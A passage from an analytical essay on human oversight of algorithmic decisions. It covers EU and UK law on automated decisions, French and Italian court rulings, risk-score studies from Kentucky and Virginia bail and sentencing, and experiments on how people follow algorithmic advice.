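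Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to the preamble, further copies of an existing model share its grace period. A city could therefore buy a copy of such a model in 2029 and, if its design hadn't changed, use it for months before Article 14 applied.

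The same amendment softened organisations' existing duty to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. They must now "take measures to support" the development of that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, and has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the change took effect on 5 February 2026, when the main data-protection provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force.

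Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Article 22B keeps a restriction close to the old one for significant decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that the law now permits significant automated decisions using other data, with safeguards. Under the safeguards in Article 22C, people must receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

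A British agency can now automate many decisions that would have needed a special justification before. An automated decision on a disability-benefit claim would usually still fall under the stricter rule because it involves health data, while one on a parking permit usually wouldn't.

The definition improves on the EU text by writing the word "meaningful" into the law, but how much it demands is less clear. According to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, a decision falls outside the rules if a human reviews it, has discretion to alter it and doesn't merely rubber-stamp it. The firm expects the data-protection regulator, the ICO, to say more in guidance. An agency can easily establish discretion by writing it into a job description, but whether a review is more than a rubber stamp depends on things the agency might not record, such as what the official opened, how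 long they spent on it and whether they ever disagreed.

The law is still unsettled for cases like the housing office, where officials may depart from the score and do so for 4% of high-risk applicants. On one reading, their power to depart from it is enough human involvement. On another, the duty to consider the role of profiling lets a court treat the 4% figure as a sign that the score decided the cases. SCHUFA supports the second reading, but because it is an EU judgment made after 2020, British courts may take it into account without having to follow it.

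### A duty to check the system

If the official's involvement counts as meaningful, the Article 22C safeguards don't apply, even when the score heavily influenced the outcome. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older part of English law can provide some of the missing protection. The *Tameside* duty, named after a 1970s dispute about schools, requires public authorities to take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need for a decision.

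Tameside council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with comprehensives. A newly elected council decided to keep them, but it had little time to select pupils for the coming year, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary judged the council's plan unreasonable and ordered it to return to the earlier scheme. In the House of Lords, Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but hadn't found out whether the council could run a reasonable selection without them.

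Huq applies the same reasoning to a recommendation from software. An official who checks an applicant's income and address has inquired into the facts of the case. If the authority also relies heavily on a score, Huq would have it look into whether the system is reliable and suited to the decision. The more the authority relies on the system, the more it should find out. The housing office might ask how often people marked as high risk did fall behind on rent, and whether and when anyone had tested the score on tenants like the city's own.

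A caseworker can't answer those questions in the time between cases. But the duty rests on the public authority, so its managers could commission one proper evaluation and give the results to everyone who uses the score. This would be close to the institutional oversight Green wants, except that nobody has to approve the evaluation in advance. A court examines it only if someone challenges a decision that went against them.

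In a case the Plantagenet Alliance brought about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that the authority primarily decides what to look into and how far. Courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made, not merely because more checks would have been sensible. The missing information has to be so important that deciding without it was irrational.

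This standard would probably catch an office that had no accuracy figures and followed the score anyway. It might well spare one that had read the vendor's brochure and a single validation study from another city, although that study would be weak evidence about the office's own applicants. Huq reports that the administrative lawyer Paul Craig doubts whether the standard is adequate for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at stake. Huq thinks the existing standard can accommodate AI, because the more an authority depends on a system, the less rational it is to know nothing about it. He also cites an appeal ruling, *Balajigari*, that an authority with wide discretion particularly needs the relevant information. His argument seems right about the extreme cases but is less reassuring about mediocre evaluations, which are likely to be more common.

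English law is stricter about discrimination. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in *Bridges* that South Wales Police had broken its statutory equality duty by using live facial recognition without checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force pointed out that an officer looked at every match before anyone acted on it. The judges did not accept this as a substitute for checking the software, and remarked that humans make mistakes too. The ruling doesn't create a general duty to test accuracy, but it shows that judges may not accept human review as an excuse for failing to examine a tool.

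### French and Italian rules on command of the system

French and Italian judges have instead asked whether the authority understands and controls the system it uses. In June 2018 France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that let public agencies make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. It did so partly because of the conditions attached. The agency must tell people that it used an algorithm, explain the main features on request, and decide any appeal without relying on the algorithm alone. It may not use sensitive data. If secrecy rules prevent it from explaining how the algorithm works, it can't base a decision solely on that algorithm.

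The Council added that the agency must control the algorithm, and changes to it, well enough to explain in detail and intelligibly how it handled a particular person's case. An agency therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. A model that staff retrain once a year, test and then release could be allowed, but even a highly accurate model could not if it adjusts its own weights every night as new cases come in.

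This limit also applies only when the algorithm is the sole basis for the decision, so adding an official can again take a decision outside it. French administrative law narrows this gap with a duty of disclosure that also covers partly automated decisions. On request, an agency must disclose how and to what degree the algorithm contributed to the decision, what data it used, and which parameters and weights it applied to the person's case. Agencies can look up the weights, but the degree of contribution is harder to establish if officials always see the score before making their own judgment.

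The Italian cases began with a school reform in 2015, when the education ministry used software to assign thousands of teachers to posts across the country. The software sent some teachers far from home, or to kinds of post they hadn't asked for, while colleagues ranked below them did better. Nobody could explain why. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled in favour of a group of these teachers. It accepted the automation of a large, repetitive procedure and saw advantages in speed and impartiality, but it treated the algorithm as an administrative rule in mathematical form. The ministry therefore had to make the rule knowable, including who wrote it, how it was created, its priorities and the data it used. It also had to translate the formula into legal terms that a judge could review in full.

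The ruling also means that officials cannot leave discretion to the software. They have to exercise it earlier, when they design the rules, and must keep testing and updating those rules afterwards. In the bail example, this would make steps 1 to 4 part of the legal decision, open to challenge like any other administrative rule, and the judge would no longer be the only person who has to give reasons.

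That December the Council of State went further, rejecting a lower Rome court's view that software could never replace an official's own examination of such cases. It saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions without discretion. It also held that companies supplying tools for exercising public power must accept the transparency that goes with that power and cannot use confidentiality to keep their software secret, so SCHUFA's trade-secrecy argument would probably have failed there.

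These rules cover choices that a review of individual files misses, but they don't show whether anyone reads the files. Even if a court explained every score from the Public Safety Assessment, a judge could still anchor on it. The Italian court's December ruling still requires that a person be able to control, confirm or refute the automated result. It cites *Loomis*, the ruling Green criticises, as an example of the same principle.

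## Judges in Kentucky and Virginia who could overrule a risk score

A right to have an official overrule a score is worth little if officials never use that power or use it badly. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia have had risk scores for many years and have often used their freedom to depart from them. Both states have court records from before and after a change in the rules, so researchers can study the effects of the scores and the rules.

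### Kentucky's law of 2011

Kentucky's incarcerated population grew sharply between 2000 and 2010. In response, the legislature passed House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011. The law required judges setting bail to consider a risk assessment, which had been optional. It also made release without money bail the default for anyone rated low or moderate risk, but set no default for people rated high risk.

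People who can't pay money bail stay in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man who spent 83 days in jail before his trial because he couldn't pay the $7,500 bail a Kentucky judge set in 2018.

The risk assessment was a sheet of twelve yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, a past misdemeanour conviction 2, and a missed court date usually 2. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 to 24 high. The burglary suspect in the bail example would have scored at least 11 points, so the default would have been to release him without money bail unless his other answers added three or more.

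A court officer phoned the judge within 24 hours of the booking and described the arrest and the person. The judge heard the risk level but not the points, and decided in a few minutes. The defendant wasn't on the line. A judge who overrode the default had to give a reason, but saying "flight risk" was enough.

The default of release without money bail covered low- and moderate-risk cases, which were about 90% of the total, yet judges had been granting such release in only 32%. According to Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a default that matched existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. By setting the cutoff at 14 instead, legislators were deciding how many people should have to pay for their release.

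### A jump in leniency, and a slow return

In 2018, the legal scholar Megan Stevenson published the first major study of the law, using records of more than a million criminal cases to check whether trends changed abruptly when it took effect. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, and by more among people rated low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson told the outlet that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

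The share of people released from jail before trial rose much less, partly because some of those now released without paying would previously have paid for their release. Stevenson also found that missed court dates and pretrial crime increased after the law.

A sudden break at the date of a law is good evidence that the law caused it, because slow changes such as falling crime don't produce sudden breaks. But the roughly 150-page House Bill 463 also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so the people who reached a judge after June 2011 may have differed from those who reached one before. The law also made the score compulsory and attached a default to it on the same day. Stevenson's study measures the combined effect of all these changes and doesn't isolate the effect of the score.

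The drift back is harder to explain than the jump because many things can change over four and a half years, and Kentucky also replaced the scoring sheet with the Public Safety Assessment in 2013. Still, the default seems to have lost influence over time, which is the opposite of what we would expect if judges deferred to the tool more as they got used to it.

Judges also used their discretion very differently. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* reports that release without money bail ranged from 5% of cases in one county to 68% in another, under the same state law.

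### Separating the default from the score

Albright could study the default separately because Kentucky used the same scoring sheet from March 2011 to June 2013 and introduced the default partway through. Albright examined about 131,000 initial bail decisions from that period, excluding those for offences that police were to handle by citation under the new law.

Among people rated low or moderate risk, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, an increase of about half. It hardly changed among people rated high risk, to whom no default applied. This comparison helps because anything that made judges more lenient towards everyone in June 2011 would also have increased release in the high-risk group.

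One problem remains. Some judges may not have heard the risk levels until the law made them compulsory, and for those judges the score and the default were both new. Albright deals with this by comparing people just on either side of the two cut-offs:

1. *After the law, at the line between moderate and high.* People just below the line were 12.7 points more likely to get release without money bail than people just above it. They had the benefit of the default, but they also had a better label and fewer past felony convictions.
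2. *Before the law, at the same line.* The labels and the difference in convictions existed, but the default did not. The gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting it from 12.7 leaves 6.2 points for the default, provided that judges had been hearing the labels all along.
3. *At the line between low and moderate.* Here the label changes but the default doesn't, because it covers both groups. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If the label had the same effect whenever judges heard it, they were hearing it in about 7.9/9.9, or 80%, of cases before the law.
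4. *Correcting for the other 20%.* This lowers the estimate for the default to somewhere between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16% of people just above the upper line got release without money bail, so the default raised the chance by roughly 30 to 40%.

The 80% figure depends on data from before the law, which cover less than three months and so are imprecise. Albright's second test uses the same short period before the law but doesn't depend on the 80%. Judges learned almost nothing new from the label "low risk" when people charged with a misdemeanour had no risk factors. Release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points for this group, from 66%.

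The risk score and the default therefore both affected judges. At the lower line, where defendants on both sides had the same default, the better label helped the defendant by 9.9 points. At the upper line, the default helped by about 5 or 6 points. These estimates come from different defendants, so we can't conclude that labels generally matter more than defaults. But they show that an instruction about what to do can still sway a judge who has formed a view of the risk.

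Other studies suggest that recommendations themselves affect decisions. Albright cites work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on sentencing guidelines, in which officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence and the mistaken recommendations still influenced judges. Hausman found that release rates in US immigration detention fell by half after the authorities stopped recommending release, although the risk predictions changed at the same time.

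### Why a default might move a judge

Albright's explanation is about blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is public. If a judge jails someone who would have behaved well, nobody can ever see the mistake. A judge who cares about reputation will set money bail when

*q* × *K* < *p* × *B*

Here *p* is the chance that the person will commit a crime or miss court if released without money bail, and *B* is the blame the judge would get if that happened. *q* is the chance that money bail keeps the person in jail, and *K* is the downside to the judge of detaining the person.

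Suppose *p* is 0.2, *B* is 10, *q* is 0.5 and *K* is 3. The judge's penalty is 1.5 for setting money bail and 2 for release, so the judge sets money bail. Then the legislature recommends release. The judge can now point to the legislature if something goes wrong, so *B* falls to 6 and the penalty for release falls to 1.2. The judge releases the person, though the judge's estimate of the risk is still 0.2.

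The judges deferred because they feared blame, and in Kentucky this helped defendants. It could just as easily hurt them, since a judge who ignores a recommendation to detain takes on more blame than one who never received it.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Albright's results count strongly against the idea that a default matters only because it passes on a prediction. But they are also consistent with some judges following the default because they thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy, or because agreeing took less effort than giving a reason. The data cover only the first bail decision and end in mid-2013, so they can't show whether the effect of the default itself faded during the drift that Stevenson found.

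### The same default and a wider racial gap

Albright (2024), in an earlier version of the paper, found that the default increased racial differences in release without money bail, even though it applied to everyone with the same score. Before the law, judges released about 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants with low or moderate scores without money bail. The default raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants.

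Black defendants had somewhat higher scores on average. If every judge had followed the default, this difference would have left Black defendants 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to be released without money bail. The actual gap after the law was 9.3 percentage points, so most of it came from how judges used their discretion.

In a 2019 paper discussed in the *Kentucky Law Journal* article *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, Albright reported that judges overrode the default more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. The 2024 version attributes most of the gap to differences between judges, rather than to individual judges treating Black and white defendants differently. When Albright allowed each judge to respond to the default in their own way, the racial difference shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant.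 Stevenson had similarly found no remaining change in racial disparities once she allowed for different trends in different court circuits.

Suppose that in one county, 5% of 1,000 defendants are Black, and the judge releases half of all defendants without money bail. In another, 40% of 1,000 defendants are Black, and the judge releases 30%. Each judge treats Black and white defendants identically. Yet across the two counties, the judges release 42% of white defendants and only 32% of Black defendants without money bail.

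In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful the share is over 30%. Where the Black share of a judge's caseload was 10 percentage points higher, the default raised leniency by about 4 points less. The obvious way to detect selective adherence is to compare overrides across groups with the same score. An auditor who did this judge by judge would find little, and would have to make the comparison across the whole state as well.

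Nobody knows for certain why these judges responded less. Kentucky elects its judges, and Albright suggests that a default may give them less political cover in racially mixed places. These judges might also differ in experience or face more competitive elections. Prejudice is still possible even though each judge is even-handed, since a judge could be stricter with everyone because of the race of most defendants.

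### Risk scores at sentencing in Virginia

A bail judge is mainly supposed to consider whether someone will flee or offend. A sentencing judge must also decide what punishment the person deserves, and so has additional legitimate reasons to disagree with a risk score.

Virginia's legislature wanted fewer low-risk people in prison for nonviolent crimes. In the early 2000s the state introduced a risk score and recommended alternatives to prison for people who scored low enough. The ordinary sentencing guidelines still applied to people with higher scores.

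Stevenson and Doleac (2018) used Kentucky and Virginia as case studies in a brief on how judges' choices shape the effects of risk scores, and published their full study of Virginia in 2024. They found that after the score was introduced, people with low scores received shorter sentences and people with high scores received longer ones. These opposite changes suggest that judges were responding to the score, since a general change in attitudes to punishment would probably have moved both groups' sentences in the same direction.

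The score didn't achieve the legislature's goal, though. The longer and shorter sentences largely offset each other, and Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable fall in incarceration or reoffending. As in Kentucky, the tool's influence declined over time.

The longer sentences also help to separate the effect of the score from the effect of the recommendation. The state recommended leniency for people with low scores but did not ask judges to be harsher with everyone else. Some judges apparently treated a high score as a reason for severity anyway. An agency that introduces a score for one purpose can't count on officials to use it only for that purpose.

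The clearest conflict between the risk score and judges' views on sentencing was over youth. Young people reoffend more, so the tool added points for being young. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less responsible for what they do. If a 20-year-old and a 45-year-old have the same record and the same theft conviction, the 20-year-old gets the higher risk score, but many judges would say the 20-year-old deserves the shorter sentence. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often showed leniency to young defendants whom the tool rated high risk.

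A judge who does this may believe the score completely but disagree about how much risk should count, so studies that treat every such departure as a bad prediction will underestimate judges. But if this leniency means setting aside one of the tool's strongest predictors, judges also give up much of the reduction in crime that the tool might have brought.

Other departures are harder to defend. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges in the Virginia study also tended to depart from the advice in favour of people with certain marital and employment circumstances, and Black defendants received longer sentences relative to the advice.

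Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations to avoid prison. Fewer people would have gone to prison, sentences would have been shorter, and reoffending would have been slightly higher. This is close to what the legislature had asked for. But they assumed that people who went to prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had used facts the tool didn't have to pick out the more dangerous people at each score, always following the recommendations would have led to more crime than they estimated.

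In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan (2020) also studied Virginia, using sentencing records and a survey of judges to examine why judges so often fail to use risk assessments consistently. They concluded that risk assessment won't do much to reduce mass incarceration unless lawmakers and judges regulate how judges use it. The Virginia legislature had decided which people it wanted to keep out of prison, but it let each judge choose how much weight to give that decision.

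### What the warnings in *State v. Loomis* could change

In *State v. Loomis* in 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court worried instead that judges would trust a score too much. Prosecutors had connected Eric Loomis with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge referred to the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison.

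Loomis argued that he couldn't check a score whose formula was a trade secret, that he was entitled to a sentence based on himself and not on a group, and that the tool improperly considered his sex. The court rejected all three arguments but restricted the use of scores. A judge may not use one to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report containing a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

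- the company keeps the weighting of the factors secret
- the scores describe groups and can't identify a particular high-risk individual
- no study had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's own population
- some studies had raised the question of whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- such tools need constant monitoring and updating.

The warnings give judges reasons to trust the score less. They might have made judges in Virginia less likely to give longer sentences to people with high scores, if those judges were treating the scores as more certain than they were. We don't know whether warnings would have had this effect, since neither study tested one. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment, people's estimates moved towards a number even though they knew it was worthless.

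The warnings seem irrelevant to most of what the studies found. Judges who were already using the tool less don't need to hear that it has limitations. Someone who follows a default to avoid blame may already know that the score is weak, but will still be safer following it. A judge who is lenient with a 20-year-old is making a judgement about responsibility, which none of the warnings cover.

The warning about minority offenders concerns bias in the scores, but the racial gap in Kentucky widened because judges in places with more Black defendants were less willing to be lenient when a defendant's score was low or moderate. If anything, a general warning that scores are unreliable gives judges a respectable reason to disregard any score, including one that favours the defendant.

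The court's requirement to give independent reasons is more promising, because the judge has to do something to meet it. But such a duty can achieve very little, as in Kentucky, where two words satisfied it. Its effect also depends on when it applies. Kentucky's judges had to explain themselves when they departed from the default, which made following it easier. Wisconsin's judges have to give reasons for the sentence apart from the score. This at least makes them look for other reasons, but a judge who has already settled on a sentence can nearly always find some in the file.

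### Whether overrides preserve judgement or bring back bias

Supporters of the final-decision mandate can point to Virginia judges' leniency towards young people. The judges used their discretion as intended, acting on a consideration that was left out of the tool but has a long history in law. Critics can point to the harsher departures for Black defendants in Virginia, and to Kentucky, where the state offered everyone with the same score the same benefit but judges delivered it unequally.

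Which reading is right depends partly on the decision's purpose. If the law allows the official to pursue goals that the score doesn't measure, many overrides will be legitimate even when they make predictions worse. If the official and the tool serve the same goal, we can compare how well each achieves it.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges whom the law allowed to consider only the risk of misconduct. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain what seems to separate the two groups, but caution that the study covers only 62 judges. The better judges were less likely to release people in cases with aggravating circumstances or violent charges against an adult. The weaker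 judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct.

So information outside the score can improve a decision, but most of these judges didn't use it well. This evidence favours the critics on bail, although we can't tell from an average whether a particular override was wrong. It also doesn't show whether judges decide better with a score than without one, which a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was designed to test.

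A court system could let judges make the final decision and still try to learn which overrides help. It would need to record a specific reason for each override, such as an out-of-state address or a threat to a witness, and later check how people released for that reason behaved. It would learn less about people whom judges detained. Kentucky's "flight risk" would be nearly useless because it gives the judge's conclusion without the fact behind it.

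When judges override a risk score for a reason the state accepts, the state could also change the tool. Virginia, for example, could set a different threshold for defendants under 25 so that their youth counted less against them. Every young defendant would then get the same allowance, including any whom a judge would have denied it because of race. But the people who set the threshold would decide how much youth should excuse, and a judge who thought a particular 20-year-old deserved more or less leniency would still have to override the recommendation.

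## Experiments that gave decision-makers algorithmic advice

Court records from Kentucky and Virginia show what judges decided with a score, but not what they would have decided in the same cases without one. Researchers can estimate the difference by randomly choosing which cases come with advice, or what the advice is, and comparing the decisions. Most such experiments use volunteers and made-up cases, but a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, used judicial officers and real defendants.

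### A bail trial in Wisconsin

Dane County introduced the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in 2017 and agreed to test it at the same time. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial. A clerk numbered each case as it came in, and court staff gave the judge a printout only if the number was even. The printout showed the PSA scores, a recommendation, and the criminal history behind them. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job, family or record. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court that costs nothing up front.

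The first year produced 1,891 cases. The judge gave 705 signature bonds without the printout and 705 with it, in groups of almost equal size, so the printout made the judge neither harsher nor more lenient overall. But it did affect who got the bonds, as figures from Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show:

| | No printout | Printout |
|---|---|---|
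| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 659 (70%) | 716 (76%) |
| Tool recommended cash, judge gave a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, judge required cash | 89 | 70 |

The judge agreed with the tool in 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, to about three in four cases. A court that looked only at the right-hand column could mistake all of that agreement for the judge following the tool.

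Finding out whether the printout made decisions more accurate is harder, since nobody knows how people who had to post cash would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomisation lets us work out the difference in mistakes between the two groups, though not the total in either. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. Without the printout, the judge gives signature bonds to 500 people who behave and 220 who commit a new crime. With it, the figures are 510 and 210. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave on a signature bond, so if 10 more of them got one, 10 fewer faced cash bail needlessly. The judge also gave 10 fewer bonds to people who reoffended, which makes 20 fewer mistakes in all.

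In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference. They also estimated that the tool, deciding alone, would have required cash from more people who didn't need it. This seems to contradict the study by Angelova and colleagues, in which most judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, but part of the tool's worse result comes from the threshold Dane County chose. The tool recommended cash in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in 25% when deciding without a printout. With a higher threshold, the same scores would have led to fewer needless demands for cash but more releases that went wrong.

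Whether the judge did better than the tool also depends on how bad each mistake is. The judge clearly did better if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data don't show which did better.

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report the trial's final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They found that the printout moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45% got signature bonds when the judge had the printout and 58% when the judge didn't. But the share of people who went on to commit a new crime didn't differ significantly between the printout group (28%) and the other group (27%), and neither did missed hearings, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

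Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the scores didn't separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County, which wouldn't be unusual. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, which compared pairs of people where one went on to offend or miss court and the other didn't. The tools gave the first person the higher score in 64% to 73% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

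The other explanation is that bail makes little difference. By the researchers' estimate, only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If the printout changes 6 decisions in every 100, and bail affects the behaviour of 5 defendants in every 100, we would expect the printout to change the behaviour of about 3 defendants in 1,000. A trial of this kind could not detect an effect that small, even if every change was an improvement.

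So the printout could have influenced the officials even though it was found to have "no effect" on outcomes. Danser and colleagues conclude that the tool did no harm, but some people with high scores had to find cash because of it, and the public gained no measurable benefit.

The trial covers one county. The same officials handled cases with and without printouts, so they may have learned what the tool tends to recommend and applied it in cases without one. That would make the measured effect smaller than the true one. Because the lawyers could see the printout whenever the judge could, some of its influence may have come through their arguments.

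### Reviewers who share the tool's prejudice

In the Netherlands, the public-administration researchers Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked members of the public to assess teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. They followed the two about equally, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reported no evidence of automation bias. Participants gave the algorithm no special authority, but they may still have trusted both sources too much.

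A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants showed selective adherence: they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. This pattern did not appear in a third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. The researchers suspect that a recent scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may not last, and officials elsewhere may not share it.

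The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers catch discrimination by the tool itself. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking, rather than a sample of public officials, in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock, or played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

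About a third of the professionals decided without algorithmic advice. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" model, which used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. The rest saw recommendations from a "fair" model that used neither. The researchers told people using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Gaudeul and colleagues found that, despite the warning, participants followed the generic model's recommendations as often as others followed the fair model's, 55% of the time. Tossing a coin between two applicants would match the recommendation about half the time, so participants were far from following it blindly. But their overrides did not remove the discrimination that the generic model introduced. The warning was broadly similar to those Wisconsin attaches to COMPAS scores, and this result gives little reason to expect those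 warnings to have much effect.

The fair model reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. Before choosing, 60% of the professionals said they preferred German applicants, with Germans and Italians each favouring their own nationality. They then overrode the fair model in line with such preferences. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

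The professionals were paid for picking high performers but not for treating applicants equally, which complicates the comparison with public officials. In interviews, some said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Public officials have a legal duty to treat people equally and usually have no bonus at stake, but those whose managers count fraud cases caught or debts recovered have a similar incentive.

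### When a better prediction changes the policy

A score can also affect how much officials care about risk. Suppose a judge would accept a 30% risk that a defendant misses court, because the defendant would lose a job if jailed. A score might correct the judge's estimate of the risk from 20% to 28%, and the judge would still release the defendant. Or it might also make risk so prominent that the judge now accepts only a 25% risk and requires cash bail. The judge's prediction improves in both cases, but in the second, bail policy also becomes stricter without anyone having decided to change it.

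Green and Chen found this kind of shift in laboratory-style experiments whose participants were not serving officials. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* that the shift could undermine a policy's goals even when predictions improve.

We can't tell whether this happened in Dane County. The judge became stricter with people who scored 5, but may have either learned something about them or started to give risk more weight. The unchanged total of signature bonds suggests that the judge didn't become more cautious in general. The judge may still have become more sensitive to differences in risk, treating high scorers more harshly and low scorers more gently. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask judges to estimate the risk as well as make a decision.

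### Two scores for the same applicant

Two equally good models can score the same person differently, and which one an agency buys is arbitrary from that person's point of view. Lee and colleagues tested whether the choice of model affects decisions at a selective American university, where admissions officers see a score from 1 to 10 next to each application. The reviewers were experienced professionals, but they were university staff rather than government officials.

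The researchers built two models in the same way, but trained one on a single year of past applicants and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate, yet gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which score to display. This avoided giving anyone a score from a model known to be worse, which would have been hard to justify ethically.

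Where the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.0% of applicants shown with their lower score and 4.4% of those shown with their higher score. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that reviewers mostly kept the arbitrary variation in scores from affecting admissions.

The data rule out an average effect of much more than one percentage point, but an increase of one point would still raise a 4% chance of admission by a quarter. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a large effect on who fills the class than against a meaningful effect on a borderline applicant's chances. Lee and colleagues also found no consistent effect among applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model, who had a much better chance of admission.

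The experiment also had no group of applicants without scores, so it can't show whether having scores at all changed how reviewers read applications. It shows only that they didn't respond much to a 7 in place of a 5. They may have ignored the scores, or they may have used them but treated small differences as unimportant. The university had told reviewers that the score was a rough guide to where to spend their attention. They also had essays and references to read, and nobody was admitted or rejected on the score alone. If a benefits office instead investigated everyone who scored above 7, arbitrary variation in the scores would determine whether some people near the cutoff were investigated.

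### Anchoring against the clock

Officials often have less time than an admissions reader. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. The task resembles scoring a person's risk in that the answer is a number on a scale, though the experts weren't public officials. They judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a time limit.

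The AI made the experts more accurate overall and reduced the harm from the time limit. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone became wrong after seeing a bad estimate. These errors were no more frequent under the time limit, but they were larger because the experts relied on the AI more. Even without a time limit, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier judgement. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

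Some of the 7% might have changed their answers anyway, since people who judge the same image twice don't always give the same answer, and no group repeated the task without the AI. The findings on experience are also tentative because the study had only 28 participants. Still, the result should worry a busy agency, because its average accuracy could rise after it introduces a tool while people who receive a wrong score get less accurate decisions than before.

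### Remedies and what they cost

In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, committing to a diagnosis before seeing the advice led radiologists to reject good advice along with bad. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment had also judged every image alone, two weeks before they saw any advice, but they still moved towards it. That first round wasn't designed as a safeguard, but the result suggests that having once reached a view offers limited protection against being swayed. A first estimate is perhaps more valuable as a record for measuring reliance, and it requires one extra entry per case.

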